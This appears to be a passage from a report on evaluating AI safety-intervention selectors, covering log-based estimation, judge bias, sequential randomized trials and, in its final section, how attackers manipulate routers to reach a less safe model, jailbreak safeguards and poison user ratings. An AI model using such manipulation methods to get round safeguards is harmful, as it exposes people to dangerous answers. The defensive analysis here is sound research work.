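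What counts as an action also matters. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, treated each whole response as the action and used one model's logged responses to evaluate other models. Even with stabilized weights, weighting the logged responses ranked pairs of models correctly only 47% of the time, no better than guessing, because the logging model had too rarely written the kind of text that the other models typically write. *The Replay Gap* (2026) makes the same point about agents that switch models partway through a task. If the action is instead a choice among five interventions, the old selector could easily have tried them all. Landesberg and Narayan accept that logs may still be usable for such small sets of choices.

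### Information missing from the log

Weighting also assumes that the log contains everything that influenced both the old selector's choice and the outcome. Anthropic, for example, says it considers account trust signals, and it offers verification programs for security and life sciences organizations. If the selector uses such signals but the log omits them, estimates from the log will be misleading.

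Suppose that half the messages that look alike in the log come from trusted accounts. The selector passes 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Passing a message leads to harm 2% of the time for trusted accounts and 20% of the time for the others. The harm rate among passed messages in the log is 3.8%, but it would be 11% if the selector passed everything. Weighting by propensities estimated from this log leaves the 3.8% unchanged, because every message appears to have had a 50% chance of passing. The doubly robust estimator doesn't help either, since it relies on the same log.

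The best remedy is to log the signals. If privacy rules prevent that, a selector that randomizes can record the probability it used, here 0.9 or 0.1, without the reason for it. Weighting by the recorded probabilities gives the correct 11%. A selector that never randomizes has no such probability to record. If two messages look identical in its log but received different interventions, the log must omit something that affected the choice. Overlap in such a log is therefore a sign of confounding.

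Users' own choices, such as turning off automatic model switching in Claude, create a similar problem. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are ever enough to remove confounding from routing data.

*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) proposes a way to compare models despite hidden differences between users. The operator reruns stored prompts to get each model's answer, as described in the first section, and runs a small randomized experiment to learn how users judge answers of each kind. Let r(x, m) be the average outcome in the experiment when prompt x gets answer m. The value of model *a* for prompt x is then the average of r(x, m) over the answers that *a* produces. The comparison doesn't need the ordinary log to be valid, but the log can reduce random error.

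In one test on news summaries, with simulated logs and experiments, the logs helped only when the experiment was very small. With 2,000 logged results, the best method that used the log scored 0.0128 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than always picking the best model. A method that used only the experiment scored 0.0170 lower with 20 randomized results and 0.0121 lower with 200, a tenth as many results as the log contained.

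The proof covers only single exchanges, because in a longer conversation the user's hidden state affects the later prompts. It also assumes that the choice of model affects the outcome only through the text of the answer. This assumption is doubtful when users can see the switch, because many ChatGPT users in 2025 were angry about being switched at all.

### The old choice as a source of information

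If the old selector, or a human reviewer, used information that the log lacks, its choices reveal some of that information. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, showed how a treatment regime can use this information. For example, a doctor may choose a gentler drug because a patient looks frail, although no database records frailty. Even a regime learned from a perfect randomized trial could therefore do worse than the doctor.

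For a single decision, ordinary logs and a randomized experiment together are enough to recover the hidden difference. In the trust example, an experiment would show that passing every message through leads to harm 11% of the time. The log shows 3.8% for the half that the old selector passed. The rate for the half it held back must then be

(11% − 0.5 × 3.8%) / 0.5 = 18.2%

A new selector that took the old one's choice as an input could treat these two groups differently without ever receiving the trust signals.

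For a series of decisions, Laurendeau and colleagues study "initiation regimes", which follow the human up to some point and then hand over to an algorithm. When they hand over depends on the patient's history and the human's choices so far. The best initiation regime is on average at least as good as both the human and the best purely algorithmic regime, because the options include never handing over and handing over at the start. In a simulation of back pain treatment, physicians scored 9.80, the algorithmic regime 9.88 and the initiation regime 10.10 (higher is better). In a modified version where hidden information mattered more for the effects of treatment, the scores were 8.64, 10.55 and 11.23.

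Laurendeau and colleagues prove that a sequential trial plus a separate set of ordinary records is not enough to identify the best of these regimes. One design that can identify it lets people follow their usual care until a randomly chosen moment, then randomizes their treatment. A safety team could similarly let human reviewers handle a conversation until a randomly chosen moment, then randomize among acceptable interventions, though nobody appears to have tried this.

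### A router trained on simulated logs

Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (May 2025) ran the closest test of these methods on language models in *Causal LLM Routing*, which they described as the first work to learn a router from this kind of log. They used two public datasets, RouterBench and SPROUT, which contain results for every prompt from 11 and 13 models respectively. To imitate a log, they kept one model's result for each prompt, favoring models that had answered it well, and hid the rest. The outcome was accuracy minus λ times cost.

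They computed doubly robust estimates of what each model would have scored on each prompt. They then trained a neural network to minimize regret, the difference between the estimated scores of the best model and the chosen model. The table gives the average outcome on SPROUT over ten repetitions.

| Training method | λ = 0 | λ = 500 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of all models for every prompt | 86.0 | 67.0 | 58.8 |
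| Baseline that ignores how the log arose | 66.9 | 54.1 | 39.0 |
| Predict each model's outcome, pick the highest | 83.3 | 63.2 | 54.3 |
| The same, fitted to doubly robust estimates | 83.5 | 63.6 | 54.6 |
| Doubly robust estimates, minimizing regret | 85.0 | 65.5 | 57.0 |

The final method comes within two points of a router trained on complete data, which is encouraging for an operator who has only logs. Tsiourvas and colleagues say the baseline does poorly because it ignores how the log was produced, but the table gives limited support for this. When λ is 0, cost doesn't count and both the baseline and the method below it just predict accuracy from the log, so the 16-point gap between them must have some other cause. Switching to doubly robust estimates adds only 0.2 to 0.4 points, and minimizing regret adds more. One of the paper's other corrected methods did worse than the baseline whenever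 λ was 300 or higher.

The simulated log also violates the paper's assumption of ignorability. If answers score 0 or 1, a model was about 2.7 times as likely to enter the log for a prompt it got right as for one it got wrong. A model that is right half the time would therefore appear to be right about 73% of the time. No method that uses only the prompt can fully correct this bias. It did little damage here, probably because it inflated all the models' scores in much the same way. A safety selector that gives the strict intervention the hardest cases would make one option look better than another, and the same methods would find that bias harder to correct.

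### Errors in the judge

So far we have treated Y as known, but it is usually estimated by a judge. Suppose the judge's score is S = Y + b + noise, where b is a consistent bias, such as higher scores for long answers or a cautious tone. Averaging more scores reduces the noise but not b. The bias doesn't affect the ranking of interventions if it is the same for all of them, but it can change the ranking if the judge scores refusals more leniently than guided answers.

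If the judge is biased, more data can make matters worse by making the operator more confident in a wrong estimate. Suppose a judge's scores are 0.03 too high on average and have a standard deviation of 0.4. A 95% confidence interval from 100 conversations then contains the true value 88% of the time. With 1,000 conversations, that falls to 34%, and with 10,000 it is almost zero. Landesberg and Narayan observed this problem with real models. They compared five systems on 4,961 prompts, using GPT-5's scores as the truth and a cheaper judge for most of the scoring. Intervals based on the raw judge scores missed the true value in all 50 repetitions.

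Frauen and colleagues conclude that without some unbiased labels, the true effect cannot be recovered from a biased judge's scores at all. With a small random sample of trusted labels, the operator can estimate the bias and subtract it:

V̂(a) = (average of S over all conversations) + (average of Y − S over the trusted sample)

Correcting the judge's scores with a trusted grader's labels is another use of the doubly robust estimator. The judge's score is the prediction, and whether a trusted grader labeled the conversation takes the place of the intervention. *Meta-Router* (2025) uses this correspondence to train routers on a mixture of cheap preference ratings and scarce reliable labels. The judge's bias may vary with the message, so the correction can also depend on the message.

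Landesberg and Narayan learned a correction from trusted labels on one system's responses, and with it their intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. With trusted labels for 5% of the data, they ranked pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time. But the correction failed for a deliberately unhelpful system, which it overrated by 0.31, so they recommend checking the correction on a few trusted labels from every system.

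For a safety menu, this means labeling a separate sample for each intervention, because a refusal, a guided answer and a weaker model's answer differ in style at least as much as those systems did. The number of trusted labels also limits the precision. If Y − S has a standard deviation of 0.3, 200 labels for an intervention leave a standard error of 2.1 points, no matter how many conversations the judge has scored.

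## How would a sequentially randomized trial test a selector?

An operator that controls its selector can assign interventions at random instead of relying on old logs. Random assignment makes every propensity known and balances hidden differences between users on average. But live trials take time, and some people in them get an intervention that turns out to be worse, so an operator should save trials for questions that faster, less risky methods can't answer.

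### When rerunning is enough

For single stored messages, running each message under both interventions gives a more precise comparison than randomly assigning it to one. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the operator can generate 4,000 answers. If it randomly assigns 2,000 messages to each intervention, the difference between the average scores has a standard error of 0.0095. If it instead runs 2,000 messages under both interventions, and a message's two scores have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 0.0042. Much of the variation in scores comes from how hard the messages are, which cancels out when both interventions handle the same messages. Randomization would need 20,000 messages to be as precise.

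Rerunning works as long as the operator can restore everything that reacts to the model. The operator can do this for an AI agent in a sandbox, a closed test environment that can be reset before trying another intervention, but not for a live website or a person. Suppose a user replied to a refusal with "I'm a nurse and I need this for tonight's shift." Replaying that reply after a helpful answer would be unrealistic, because the user would have had no reason to send it.

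### Simulated users

Simulated users, such as those Wu and colleagues used to look a few turns ahead, make it possible to repeat whole conversations. But the results are useful only if the simulated users react as people would.

The results may also depend on which model simulates the users. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) describes simulated conversations among groups of language models. In 150 runs with Llama 3.3 70B, the same safety intervention had a large beneficial effect in English (1.8 standard deviations) and a harmful one in Japanese (0.8). In 80 runs with two other models, the benefit in English appeared again but the harm in Japanese did not. An operator that used one model to simulate all its users could easily mistake an effect specific to that model for one that occurs in people.

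Simulation can still help before a trial by exposing software errors, ruling out interventions that fail with every kind of simulated user, and giving rough figures for planning. The operator can also simulate the interventions it already uses and check whether simulated users reword, leave or accept help about as often as the real users in its logs. A good match would make the simulation more credible, but it would not guarantee that simulated users react realistically to a new intervention.

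### Randomizing more than once

A sequential multiple assignment randomized trial (SMART) randomly assigns each participant's first treatment and may randomly assign later ones too, often depending on how the participant responded. Lavori and Dawson proposed this kind of trial, and Murphy added a simple analysis and a sample size formula in *An experimental design for the development of adaptive treatment strategies* (2005).

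In Murphy's example, people with alcohol dependence start with either medication or cognitive behavioral therapy. After two months, clinicians classify them as responders or non-responders by how much they have been drinking. Non-responders either switch to the other treatment or step up to both treatments plus a motivational program. Responders get telephone monitoring, with or without counseling. The trial randomizes people at the start and again after two months, and the outcome is the percentage of days without alcohol over a year.

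Testing first and second treatments in separate trials has two problems. A first treatment can prepare people for the second. For example, someone who has learned to use counseling during therapy may benefit more from counseling by telephone. The first treatment also affects who still needs a second one.

Murphy illustrates this with invented numbers. Half the patients lead orderly lives and half lead chaotic ones, but nobody records which. Non-responders with orderly lives stay sober on 20% of days if they switch and 30% if they step up, compared with 15% and 10% for those with chaotic lives. These percentages are the same whichever treatment came first. But medication fails for 30% of both groups, while therapy fails for 10% of the orderly patients and 50% of the chaotic ones.

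| First treatment | Chaotic lives among non-responders | Sober days after switching | Sober days after stepping up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 50% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| Therapy | 83% | 15.8% | 13.3% |

The best second treatment therefore depends on the first, even though the first doesn't change how any individual patient responds to the second. The same could happen in a chat service. If a guided answer satisfies nearly all honest users, most of the conversations that still go badly will involve people testing the safeguards. A refusal would leave a more even mixture of honest users and people testing the safeguards. A trial of second interventions in which every conversation began with a refusal could then produce the wrong rule for conversations that began with a guided answer.

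### Two completed trials

*Evaluating Time-Varying Treatment Effects in Hybrid SMART-MRT Designs* (Li, Nahum-Shani and Dempsey, 2026) describes M-Bridge, a SMART that aimed to reduce heavy drinking among first-year college students. The trial randomized 591 students to start an online program either before the fall semester or during its first month. The program compared each student's drinking with that of other students and had students report their drinking every two weeks.

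*Modified interactive Q-learning for attenuating the impact of model misspecification* defines a non-responder as a student who reported, in any of four surveys, at least two occasions of binge drinking or one of high-intensity drinking in the past two weeks. (Binge drinking meant at least four drinks in a row for women and five for men, and high-intensity drinking meant twice as many.) The trial randomized the non-responders, 158 students or 27%, a second time, to either an email listing sources of help or an invitation to talk to an online health coach. The other students just continued to report their drinking.

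This design contains four embedded regimes, which combine an early or late start with either an email or an invitation to meet a coach for heavy drinkers. According to *Main outcomes of M-bridge* (2021), binge drinking did not differ significantly between the four regimes, or between students in the program and a control group that only filled in surveys. Among heavy drinkers, the email led to more use of health services than the invitation. Students who planned to join a fraternity or sorority seemed to benefit more from the program, with a 42% smaller increase in binge drinking than similar students in the control group.

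The lack of a difference between regimes is weak evidence that the email and the coach work equally well. Two regimes with the same starting time treat 73% of students identically, so a difference of one binge per heavy drinker would change the regime average by only about 0.27 binges. The sample was also small, with about 80 heavy drinkers getting each option. A safety trial would have the same problem if the first intervention usually worked, because few conversations would reach the second randomization.

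The treatment also may not have helped every responder in such a trial. Many of the students who never became heavy drinkers would have drunk moderately anyway, just as many conversations that go well after a safety instruction would have gone well without it.

*An Adaptive Behavioral Intervention for Weight Loss Management* (Spring, Pfammatter and colleagues, 2024) reports another SMART, which tested whether it is enough to start with a light treatment and add more if it fails. The trial gave 400 adults an app with a connected scale and activity tracker, and half also got weekly coaching calls. It randomly assigned participants who lost too little weight to either a modest or a vigorous step-up, which could include supportive messages, coaching or meal replacements.

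After six months, people who had started with the app alone had lost 2.8 kg, compared with 4.8 kg for those who had also started with a coach. The choice of extra help made no difference. Bonnie Spring, who led the trial, said in Northwestern University's *Tech can't replace human coaches in obesity treatment* (2024) that the team had expected the cheaper start to do no harm because extra help came as early as two weeks. The results disproved this. A quarter of those who started with the app alone lost at least 5% of their weight without extra help, but nobody could tell in advance who they would be.

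Selectors that let a message through and intervene only after a sign of trouble rest on a similar assumption. It may well be correct for most chats, but a careless first answer to a person in distress could do damage that a better second answer cannot undo. To find out whether it does, an operator has to test different first interventions.

### A trial of safety interventions

Nobody appears to have published a SMART that tests safety interventions on a language model. The nearest work evaluates complete systems on prepared test cases. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026), for example, describes TrajSafe, a trained monitor that decides when to intervene in multi-turn conversations. Without it, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers in 86% of the malicious test cases. TrajSafe greatly reduced the harm, while an untrained monitor intervened regardless of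 the risk and reduced it only moderately. Such tests can compare monitors, but they can't show how real users respond to a sequence of interventions.

Suppose an operator runs such a trial on questions about medicines that its classifier rates as somewhat risky. The selector randomizes each of 4,000 conversations to a safety instruction or to activation steering. A judge then scores the first answer. If the answer is safe and helpful, the conversation continues with the same intervention. Otherwise, the selector randomizes the conversation again, either to a stricter model or to a refusal that explains where to find help. At the end, trusted graders give the conversation 1 if it went well overall and 0 if it did not. The results below are invented.

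| First intervention | Judge's verdict | Second intervention | Conversations | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Good | Continue | 1,200 | 0.95 |
| Instruction | Poor | Stricter model | 400 | 0.70 |
| Instruction | Poor | Refusal | 400 | 0.50 |
| Steering | Good | Continue | 1,400 | 0.95 |
| Steering | Poor | Stricter model | 300 | 0.55 |
| Steering | Poor | Refusal | 300 | 0.50 |

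Consider the regime "add the instruction, then use the stricter model if the first answer is poor". The first two rows contain the conversations that followed it. Their plain average is 0.89, but this is too high because half of the poor answers went to refusal instead and are missing. A conversation with a good first answer had a 1/2 chance of following the regime, and one with a poor first answer had a 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 chance. Inverse weighting therefore gives them weights of 2 and 4:

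(2 × 1,200 × 0.95 + 4 × 400 × 0.70) / (2 × 1,200 + 4 × 400) = 3,400 / 4,000 = 0.85

The weights restore the correct proportions, 60% good first answers and 40% poor ones, so the result equals 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.70. With refusal as the second step, the value is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77. The 1,200 conversations with good first answers count toward both regimes, which is one reason a SMART needs fewer conversations than separate trials of each regime.

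| Embedded regime | Value |
|---|---|
| Instruction, then the stricter model if needed | 0.85 |
| Instruction, then refusal if needed | 0.77 |
| Steering, then the stricter model if needed | 0.83 |
| Steering, then refusal if needed | 0.815 |

The best regime begins with the instruction, because the stricter model succeeds in more of the conversations in which the instruction fails. This is true even though steering produced more good first answers, 70% compared with 60%, and the 2,000 conversations that began with steering had a higher average final score, 0.823 compared with 0.81.

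Murphy warns against comparing first treatments while ignoring what follows, because the result depends on how the trial assigns the second treatment. If this trial had sent 80% of the poor answers to the stricter model instead of half, the instruction would have had the higher average, 0.834 compared with 0.827. Murphy therefore recommends that the main analysis compare two complete regimes that begin with different treatments.

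### How many conversations?

With 4,000 conversations, the estimated value of each regime has a standard error of about 0.01. This is enough to conclude that, after the instruction, the stricter model is a better second step than refusal, because the difference of 0.08 is more than five times its standard error. The two best regimes differ by 0.02, which is only about 1.3 times its standard error and too small to choose between them.

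Murphy's formula for the total number of participants in a trial like this one is

n = 8 · (z₁ + z₂)² · σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the difference in value to detect and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome under a regime. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. With Δ at 0.02, the formula gives about 21,000 conversations. This is cautious because it allows for every conversation needing a second randomization. A calculation that uses the actual numbers of good and poor answers gives about 18,000.

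Standard calculators would recommend only about 14,000. *Simulation-Based Power Analysis for Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* (Petrakos, Moodie and colleagues, 2026) lists the assumptions behind such tools. One is that outcomes vary no more among responders, or among non-responders, than under the regime as a whole. The invented trial violates this assumption because nearly all conversations with a good first answer end well, while those with a poor one may end well or badly. Safety trials may often have this pattern, so an operator that relied on a calculator could easily run too small a trial.

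Petrakos and colleagues propose to simulate the trial instead. They fit statistical models to data from a small pilot study, use those models to generate an artificial trial, and check whether that trial detects the difference. They repeat this 1,000 times for each sample size. The power is the share of artificial trials that detect the difference. The method allows for different response rates and for people who drop out.

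Their example is a pilot study of self-help programs for distressed cancer patients. To detect a small effect (0.2 standard deviations) with 80% power, a trial would need 1,232 patients according to a calculator and between 1,300 and 1,400 according to the simulation. Under a stricter definition of response, which only 13% of one group and 33% of the other met, the simulation put the number at 800 to 900. The paper gives 1,267 as the calculator's figure for this definition and 1,573 for a third one, but these figures appear to be swapped, since the calculator's formula gives 1,573 for such low response rates.

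If so, the simulation roughly halves the required sample under the stricter definition. But some of this saving is doubtful, because the simulated effect tended to be slightly larger than intended. The pilot study also had only 48 patients, which the authors acknowledge limits the models. A chat operator could fit much better models to its logs.

Conversations from the same person resemble each other, so the operator should randomize users instead of individual conversations. This also prevents someone from getting a different intervention by opening a new conversation. If each user contributes four conversations whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, the operator needs 1.6 times as many conversations, about 29,000 instead of 18,000. A large service could collect these quickly, but trusted graders would have to read them all. If the operator used an automated judge for most of them, the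 operator would need to correct for the judge's bias in each arm.

Clinical researchers have seldom used SMARTs to compare multi-stage treatment strategies, which the design makes possible. Petrakos and colleagues cite a review in which 96% of published trial plans based their sample size only on comparing treatments at a single stage.

### What counts as a response?

The response rule determines who gets a second intervention, so it is part of the regime that the trial tests. Petrakos and colleagues found that changing the rule could greatly reduce the required sample, because more people then reached the treatment that distinguished the two regimes. But "use the stricter model if the first answer is dangerous" and "use the stricter model unless the first answer is excellent" are different regimes, so an operator should choose the rule it wants to use in practice, even if another would require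 a smaller sample.

The rule usually depends on an imperfect measurement. *A joint longitudinal-survival framework for dynamic treatment regimen evaluation* (Chen and Hartman, 2026) describes a design in which a patient counts as a responder if a biomarker falls by at least a set amount, although the measured value includes error. The judge in the safety trial will also misclassify some answers. This doesn't bias the comparison of regimes, because the deployed selector will make the same mistakes and the estimated values already include their effects. But if the operator later switches to a cheaper judge, the trial will not have tested the resulting regime.

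If the same judge supplied both the response and the final score, an answer that fooled it would count as a success twice, so trusted graders score the final outcome in the invented trial.

A rule with only two or three categories is best for the trial itself. Murphy advises researchers to limit the available treatments only for ethical, scientific or practical reasons, and to record everything else for later analysis. If an operator suspects that users who reworded their question need a different second step from those who complained, the operator should still randomize both groups between the same options, because otherwise the trial could not test the suspicion. Q-learning or A-learning can later use the recorded details to look for a better rule.

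Some users will leave after a poor first answer and never receive a second intervention. The operator could randomize the second intervention only when the user sends another message, and score conversations that end earlier as they stand. Those conversations still have to count toward the regimes, since a first intervention that drives people away should get a lower value.

### Randomizing at every turn

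A SMART usually has two stages, because the number of treatment sequences grows quickly with each added stage. Two stages are too few for a 30-turn conversation in which the selector decides at every turn whether to add a safety instruction. A micro-randomized trial randomizes a small choice at each of many decision points, sometimes hundreds or thousands per person, and measures the effect on what happens next, so one long conversation provides many comparisons.

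M-Bridge combined both designs. In addition to the two main randomizations, it randomized the message that asked students to report their drinking every two weeks. One message emphasized the benefits to the students themselves, and the other the benefits to other people. Li and colleagues developed a method to analyze the slow and fast choices together. It can estimate, for example, whether one message works better for students under a certain regime, or whether an early start works better when the message stays the same.

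A safety trial could randomize the model at the start of each conversation and the safety instruction at every turn. This would show whether the instruction helps one model but makes another too cautious, which two separate trials could miss.

Only some turns would be eligible for an instruction, and earlier interventions would affect which ones. In M-Bridge, students who became heavy drinkers stopped getting the messages, so the students who remained eligible under one regime could differ from those under another. Earlier methods analyzed only the people who were eligible at each point, whereas Li and colleagues average over eligibility, which keeps the groups comparable. An operator who compared only risky turns would have the same problem as the earlier methods, because a good first intervention might prevent the milder risky turns and leave only the worst.

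Their analysis covers the immediate outcome, the heaviest drinking day reported in the next survey, and they note that long-term outcomes need more care. The two-turn example in an earlier section showed that the best choice for one turn may be the wrong one for the conversation. Micro-randomization is therefore best for small decisions, such as the wording of an instruction, while the SMART compares larger decisions by their final results.

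### Changing the trial while it runs

A trial with fixed odds keeps giving people an intervention after the evidence has turned against it. I-SPY2.2, a breast cancer trial, avoids much of this. Patients who seem likely to have responded to their first drug can go straight to surgery, and the others are randomized to a second one. Norwood, Yau and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian adaptive randomization in the I-SPY2.2 sequential multiple assignment randomized trial*, describe how the trial adjusts its odds as results arrive. If ρ(a) is the current probability that treatment *a* belongs to the best regime, a common rule assigns it with probability

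π(a) = ρ(a)^ψ / Σ ρ(a′)^ψ

where the sum covers all the options and ψ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the trial reacts. Suppose one of two options has a 90% chance of being best. It then goes to 90% of new patients if ψ is 1, to 75% if ψ is 0.5, and to half of them if ψ is 0. In simulations, this approach improved results for patients during the trial and identified the best regime about as often as equal odds did. A selector could use the same rule, provided that it records the odds for every conversation so that the weights are correct.

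New interventions may also become available during the trial. Wang, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian integration G-formula for platform SMART designs allowing for adding new treatments*, study a SMART that can add treatments partway through. Changing conditions make it difficult to compare new regimes with existing ones. Suppose an existing regime scores 0.85 before the operator updates the underlying model and 0.89 afterwards, with equally many conversations in each period, so its overall average is 0.87. A new regime that starts after the update and scores 0.88 would look better, although the existing regime scored higher over the same period.

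Comparing only conversations from the same period avoids this bias but discards the earlier data. Wang and colleagues propose a compromise that uses the earlier results as prior information in the later analysis. This is useful when patients are scarce. A chat operator can collect more conversations, and its models change every few months, so it should usually keep the old regimes running and compare them with the new ones over the same period.

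### Should anyone randomize safeguards?

A trial should randomize only among acceptable interventions, as in the limited randomization of ordinary traffic described earlier. Many people would object to a company deciding by lot how well to protect someone, and the objection is convincing if one option is known to be inadequate. For people in distress, every option might have to include a crisis line, while the trial compares two ways of continuing the conversation. The operator should also decide in advance what level of harm will stop the trial.

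Developers who don't run a trial often change the safeguard for everyone at once. OpenAI did this in 2025 when it moved some sensitive conversations from reasoning models to a faster one. If OpenAI was unsure which was better, assigning the two at random would have measured the difference and exposed fewer people to the worse option than switching everyone to it.

Consent is a harder problem because most chat users have only accepted terms of service, whereas patients in a clinical trial agree to take part. An operator could ask for volunteers, but they may differ from its other users. Requiring explicit consent seems reasonable when the options differ in how they treat someone at risk, but less necessary when they differ only in the wording of an instruction.

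Some categories, such as help with biological weapons, should stay out of live trials because a trial of this size could not show that an intervention is safe enough. Even if none of 2,000 conversations led to a disaster, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate would be about one in 670. Operators should test interventions for these categories on stored or expert-written prompts, so that dangerous answers reach nobody.

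A trial that never lets a virology question through cannot measure how many harmless ones the safeguards block. Vetted professionals in the companies' access programs could volunteer for a trial with looser options, although their results might not apply to anonymous users.

### Confirming the selector

Murphy regards a SMART as a way to develop a regime, which a separate trial then confirms. Murphy suggests accepting a higher risk of false alarms in the SMART than the usual 5%, because the later trial can correct a false alarm but can't recover a good regime that the SMART missed.

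The winner's curse also affects the regime that looks best in the SMART. If all four regimes in the invented trial were equally good, the highest estimate would be too high by up to about 0.01. The overestimate could be much larger for a selector the operator built afterwards by searching many features of the conversations.

In a simple confirmatory trial, the operator fixes every part of the selector, including the judge and its thresholds, and randomizes new users between the selector and the best simple alternative, such as one intervention for each subject. Detecting a difference of 0.02 takes about 10,500 conversations, compared with 18,000 for the SMART, because every conversation follows one of the two regimes being compared. The new sample should come from the traffic that the selector will handle, although it won't include people who later learn to exploit the selector.

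*SMARTer Weight Loss Management*, a TrialX listing that showed the study as recruiting in May 2026, describes a trial of this form. It compares an adaptive program with a standard fixed program and a self-guided control group. The adaptive program starts everyone with minimal help and adds more for people who miss their target. The researchers want to know whether it achieves similar weight loss at a lower cost, so it could be worthwhile without producing more weight loss. A safety selector could likewise be worth using if it kept conversations as safe as the strictest fixed intervention did while refusing fewer people.

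## What fails when inputs are written to mislead the selector?

A trial shows how a selector performs on the messages people sent during it. Once the selector is in use, some people will word their messages to get a weaker intervention. Patients rarely do anything comparable. A few exaggerate their pain to obtain opioids, but they can't change a blood test by describing it differently. A selector's information about a conversation is mostly text, and the user wrote much of it.

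### Inputs that depend on the selector

In the formula for a selector's value, V(d) = E[Y(d(X))], the distribution of inputs X is fixed. If people adapt their messages to the selector, that distribution depends on d, and a trial can only sample the messages people wrote before they adapted. Randomization still works within the trial because users cannot influence the random number that picks the intervention. The trial's comparison is therefore valid for its own conversations but may be wrong for later ones.

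Attackers who adapt change both the mixture of subjects and how likely a subject with a given X is to be harmful. An operator can correct for the first change by reweighting the trial's results, but not the second. Suppose that 1% of messages with a low risk score are harmful during the trial. A light intervention lets through 30% of harmful requests and a strict one 2%, but the strict one makes each answer to a harmless message worse by 0.1. A fully helpful answer is worth 1, and a harmful answer is worth −10. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the worked examples below.) Per message, switching from light to strict prevents 0.28 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.028 points of harm and loses 0.099 points of helpfulness, so light is better. If attackers learn to write messages with low scores, and the harmful share rises to 10%, the switch prevents 0.28 points of harm and loses 0.09 points of helpfulness.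 Strict is now better for the same score, but the operator could not learn this from the trial's data.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 shows that safeguards can pass a fixed test and still fail against a determined attacker. An outside partner sent the model harmful requests about hacking, both plain and with 30 public jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of them. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed a jailbreak for these particular safeguards in a few hours, and it got answers to single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but not to complete long tasks reliably.

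Attackers also share what works, so their conversations are not independent. Suppose four of the 200 malicious users in a trial succeed. The success rate is 2%, with a standard error of one percentage point if the users act separately. If one of the four then posts the method online, most of the 200 could succeed the following week. Assigning interventions randomly by user accounts for repeated conversations from one person, but not for advice that passes between people. Advice can also spread between the arms of a trial, which violates the assumption that an intervention in one conversation does not affect another.

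A selector that keeps learning from users' ratings has a further weakness. Suppose honest users rate the strict intervention higher than the light one by Δ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attackers supply a share f of the ratings for each, always giving 1 to the light intervention and 0 to the strict one. The light intervention then looks better as soon as

f > Δ / (1 + Δ)

If Δ is 0.10, attackers need just over 9% of the ratings, and if Δ is 0.02, they need about 2%. The ranking of two interventions is therefore easiest to reverse when they are nearly equal. Rare kinds of message are also vulnerable, because if one has only 200 ratings, 9% is fewer than 20. An operator can avoid this by keeping the selector fixed between updates and training each update on trusted graders' labels, but the selector will then respond more slowly to new attacks.

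### The weakest intervention sets the worst case

Let s be the share of harmful requests that the strict intervention lets through, w the share that the light one lets through, and m the share of harmful requests that the selector wrongly sends to the light one. The total share that gets through is

(1 − m) · s + m · w

With s at 2% and w at 30%, a selector that is right 95% of the time lets through 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4% of harmful requests. An operator may accept that rate in order to give most honest users the lighter intervention. If attackers get the selector to misroute 80% of harmful requests, 24.4% get through, about 12 times the 2% that would get through if the operator used the strict intervention for every input.

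Halving the misrouted share to 40% would lower the total to 13.2%. Improving the light intervention so that it lets through only 5% would lower the total to 4.4%, even with 80% misrouted, and no amount of misrouting could then push it above 5%. Improving the selector gives no such guarantee, which matters if the operator can't be sure how often attackers will mislead it. If doing nothing is one of the options, the weakest intervention is usually the unassisted model, so the limit depends on the model's own safety training.

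Researchers have manipulated language model routers in published tests. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested routers that chose between GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x7B, an older and less safe open model. On 250 harmful prompts, GPT-4o alone gave harmful answers to 10.4% and Mixtral alone to 76%. The most vulnerable router normally sent half of the prompts to each model, and 42.8% of the answers were harmful. When manipulated, it sent 96.2% of the prompts to Mixtral, and 73.4% of the answers were harmful, close to the 73.5% that the formula predicts.

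The other three routers were harder to mislead. The most effective manipulation of each raised the share of harmful answers from 40–45% to 51–59%. Even without manipulation, all four routers produced about four times as many harmful answers as GPT-4o alone, because they could send inputs to a less safe model and were designed to balance quality against cost without regard to safety.

### Detecting manipulated messages

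An operator can also try to remove manipulated messages before they reach the router. RerouteGuard, a filter built by Zhang and colleagues, pairs each new message with four ordinary questions from its training data. A small neural network converts both texts in each pair to embeddings and predicts whether they are of the same kind. The filter blocks the message if the network predicts a mismatch in at least three of the four pairs.

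The researchers altered copies of 11,557 simple questions to mislead routers. They trained the network on matched pairs (two ordinary questions or two altered ones) and mismatched pairs (one of each). About half of the mismatched pairs contained the same question with and without the alteration, so the network could not rely on differences in subject. Training penalized wrong predictions and also used contrastive learning, which moved the embeddings of matched texts closer together and those of mismatched texts farther apart.

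Zhang and colleagues tested their filter, RerouteGuard, on four sets of questions and three kinds of manipulation, with equal numbers of ordinary and manipulated messages. Its accuracy rounded to 100% in 11 of the 12 combinations and was 99% in the other. A perplexity filter had an average accuracy between 50% and 68%, where guessing would give 50%. Prompt Guard, a detector from Meta, flagged nearly every message, including the ordinary ones. RerouteGuard takes about 0.009 seconds per message, which is less time than any of the four routers takes.

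Comparing pairs was important. When the researchers trained the same kind of network to classify single messages, it did about as well on open-ended questions but flagged more than 85% of the ordinary multiple-choice and mathematics questions. A detector can evidently learn what ordinary messages look like in one dataset and then flag anything unfamiliar as an attack.

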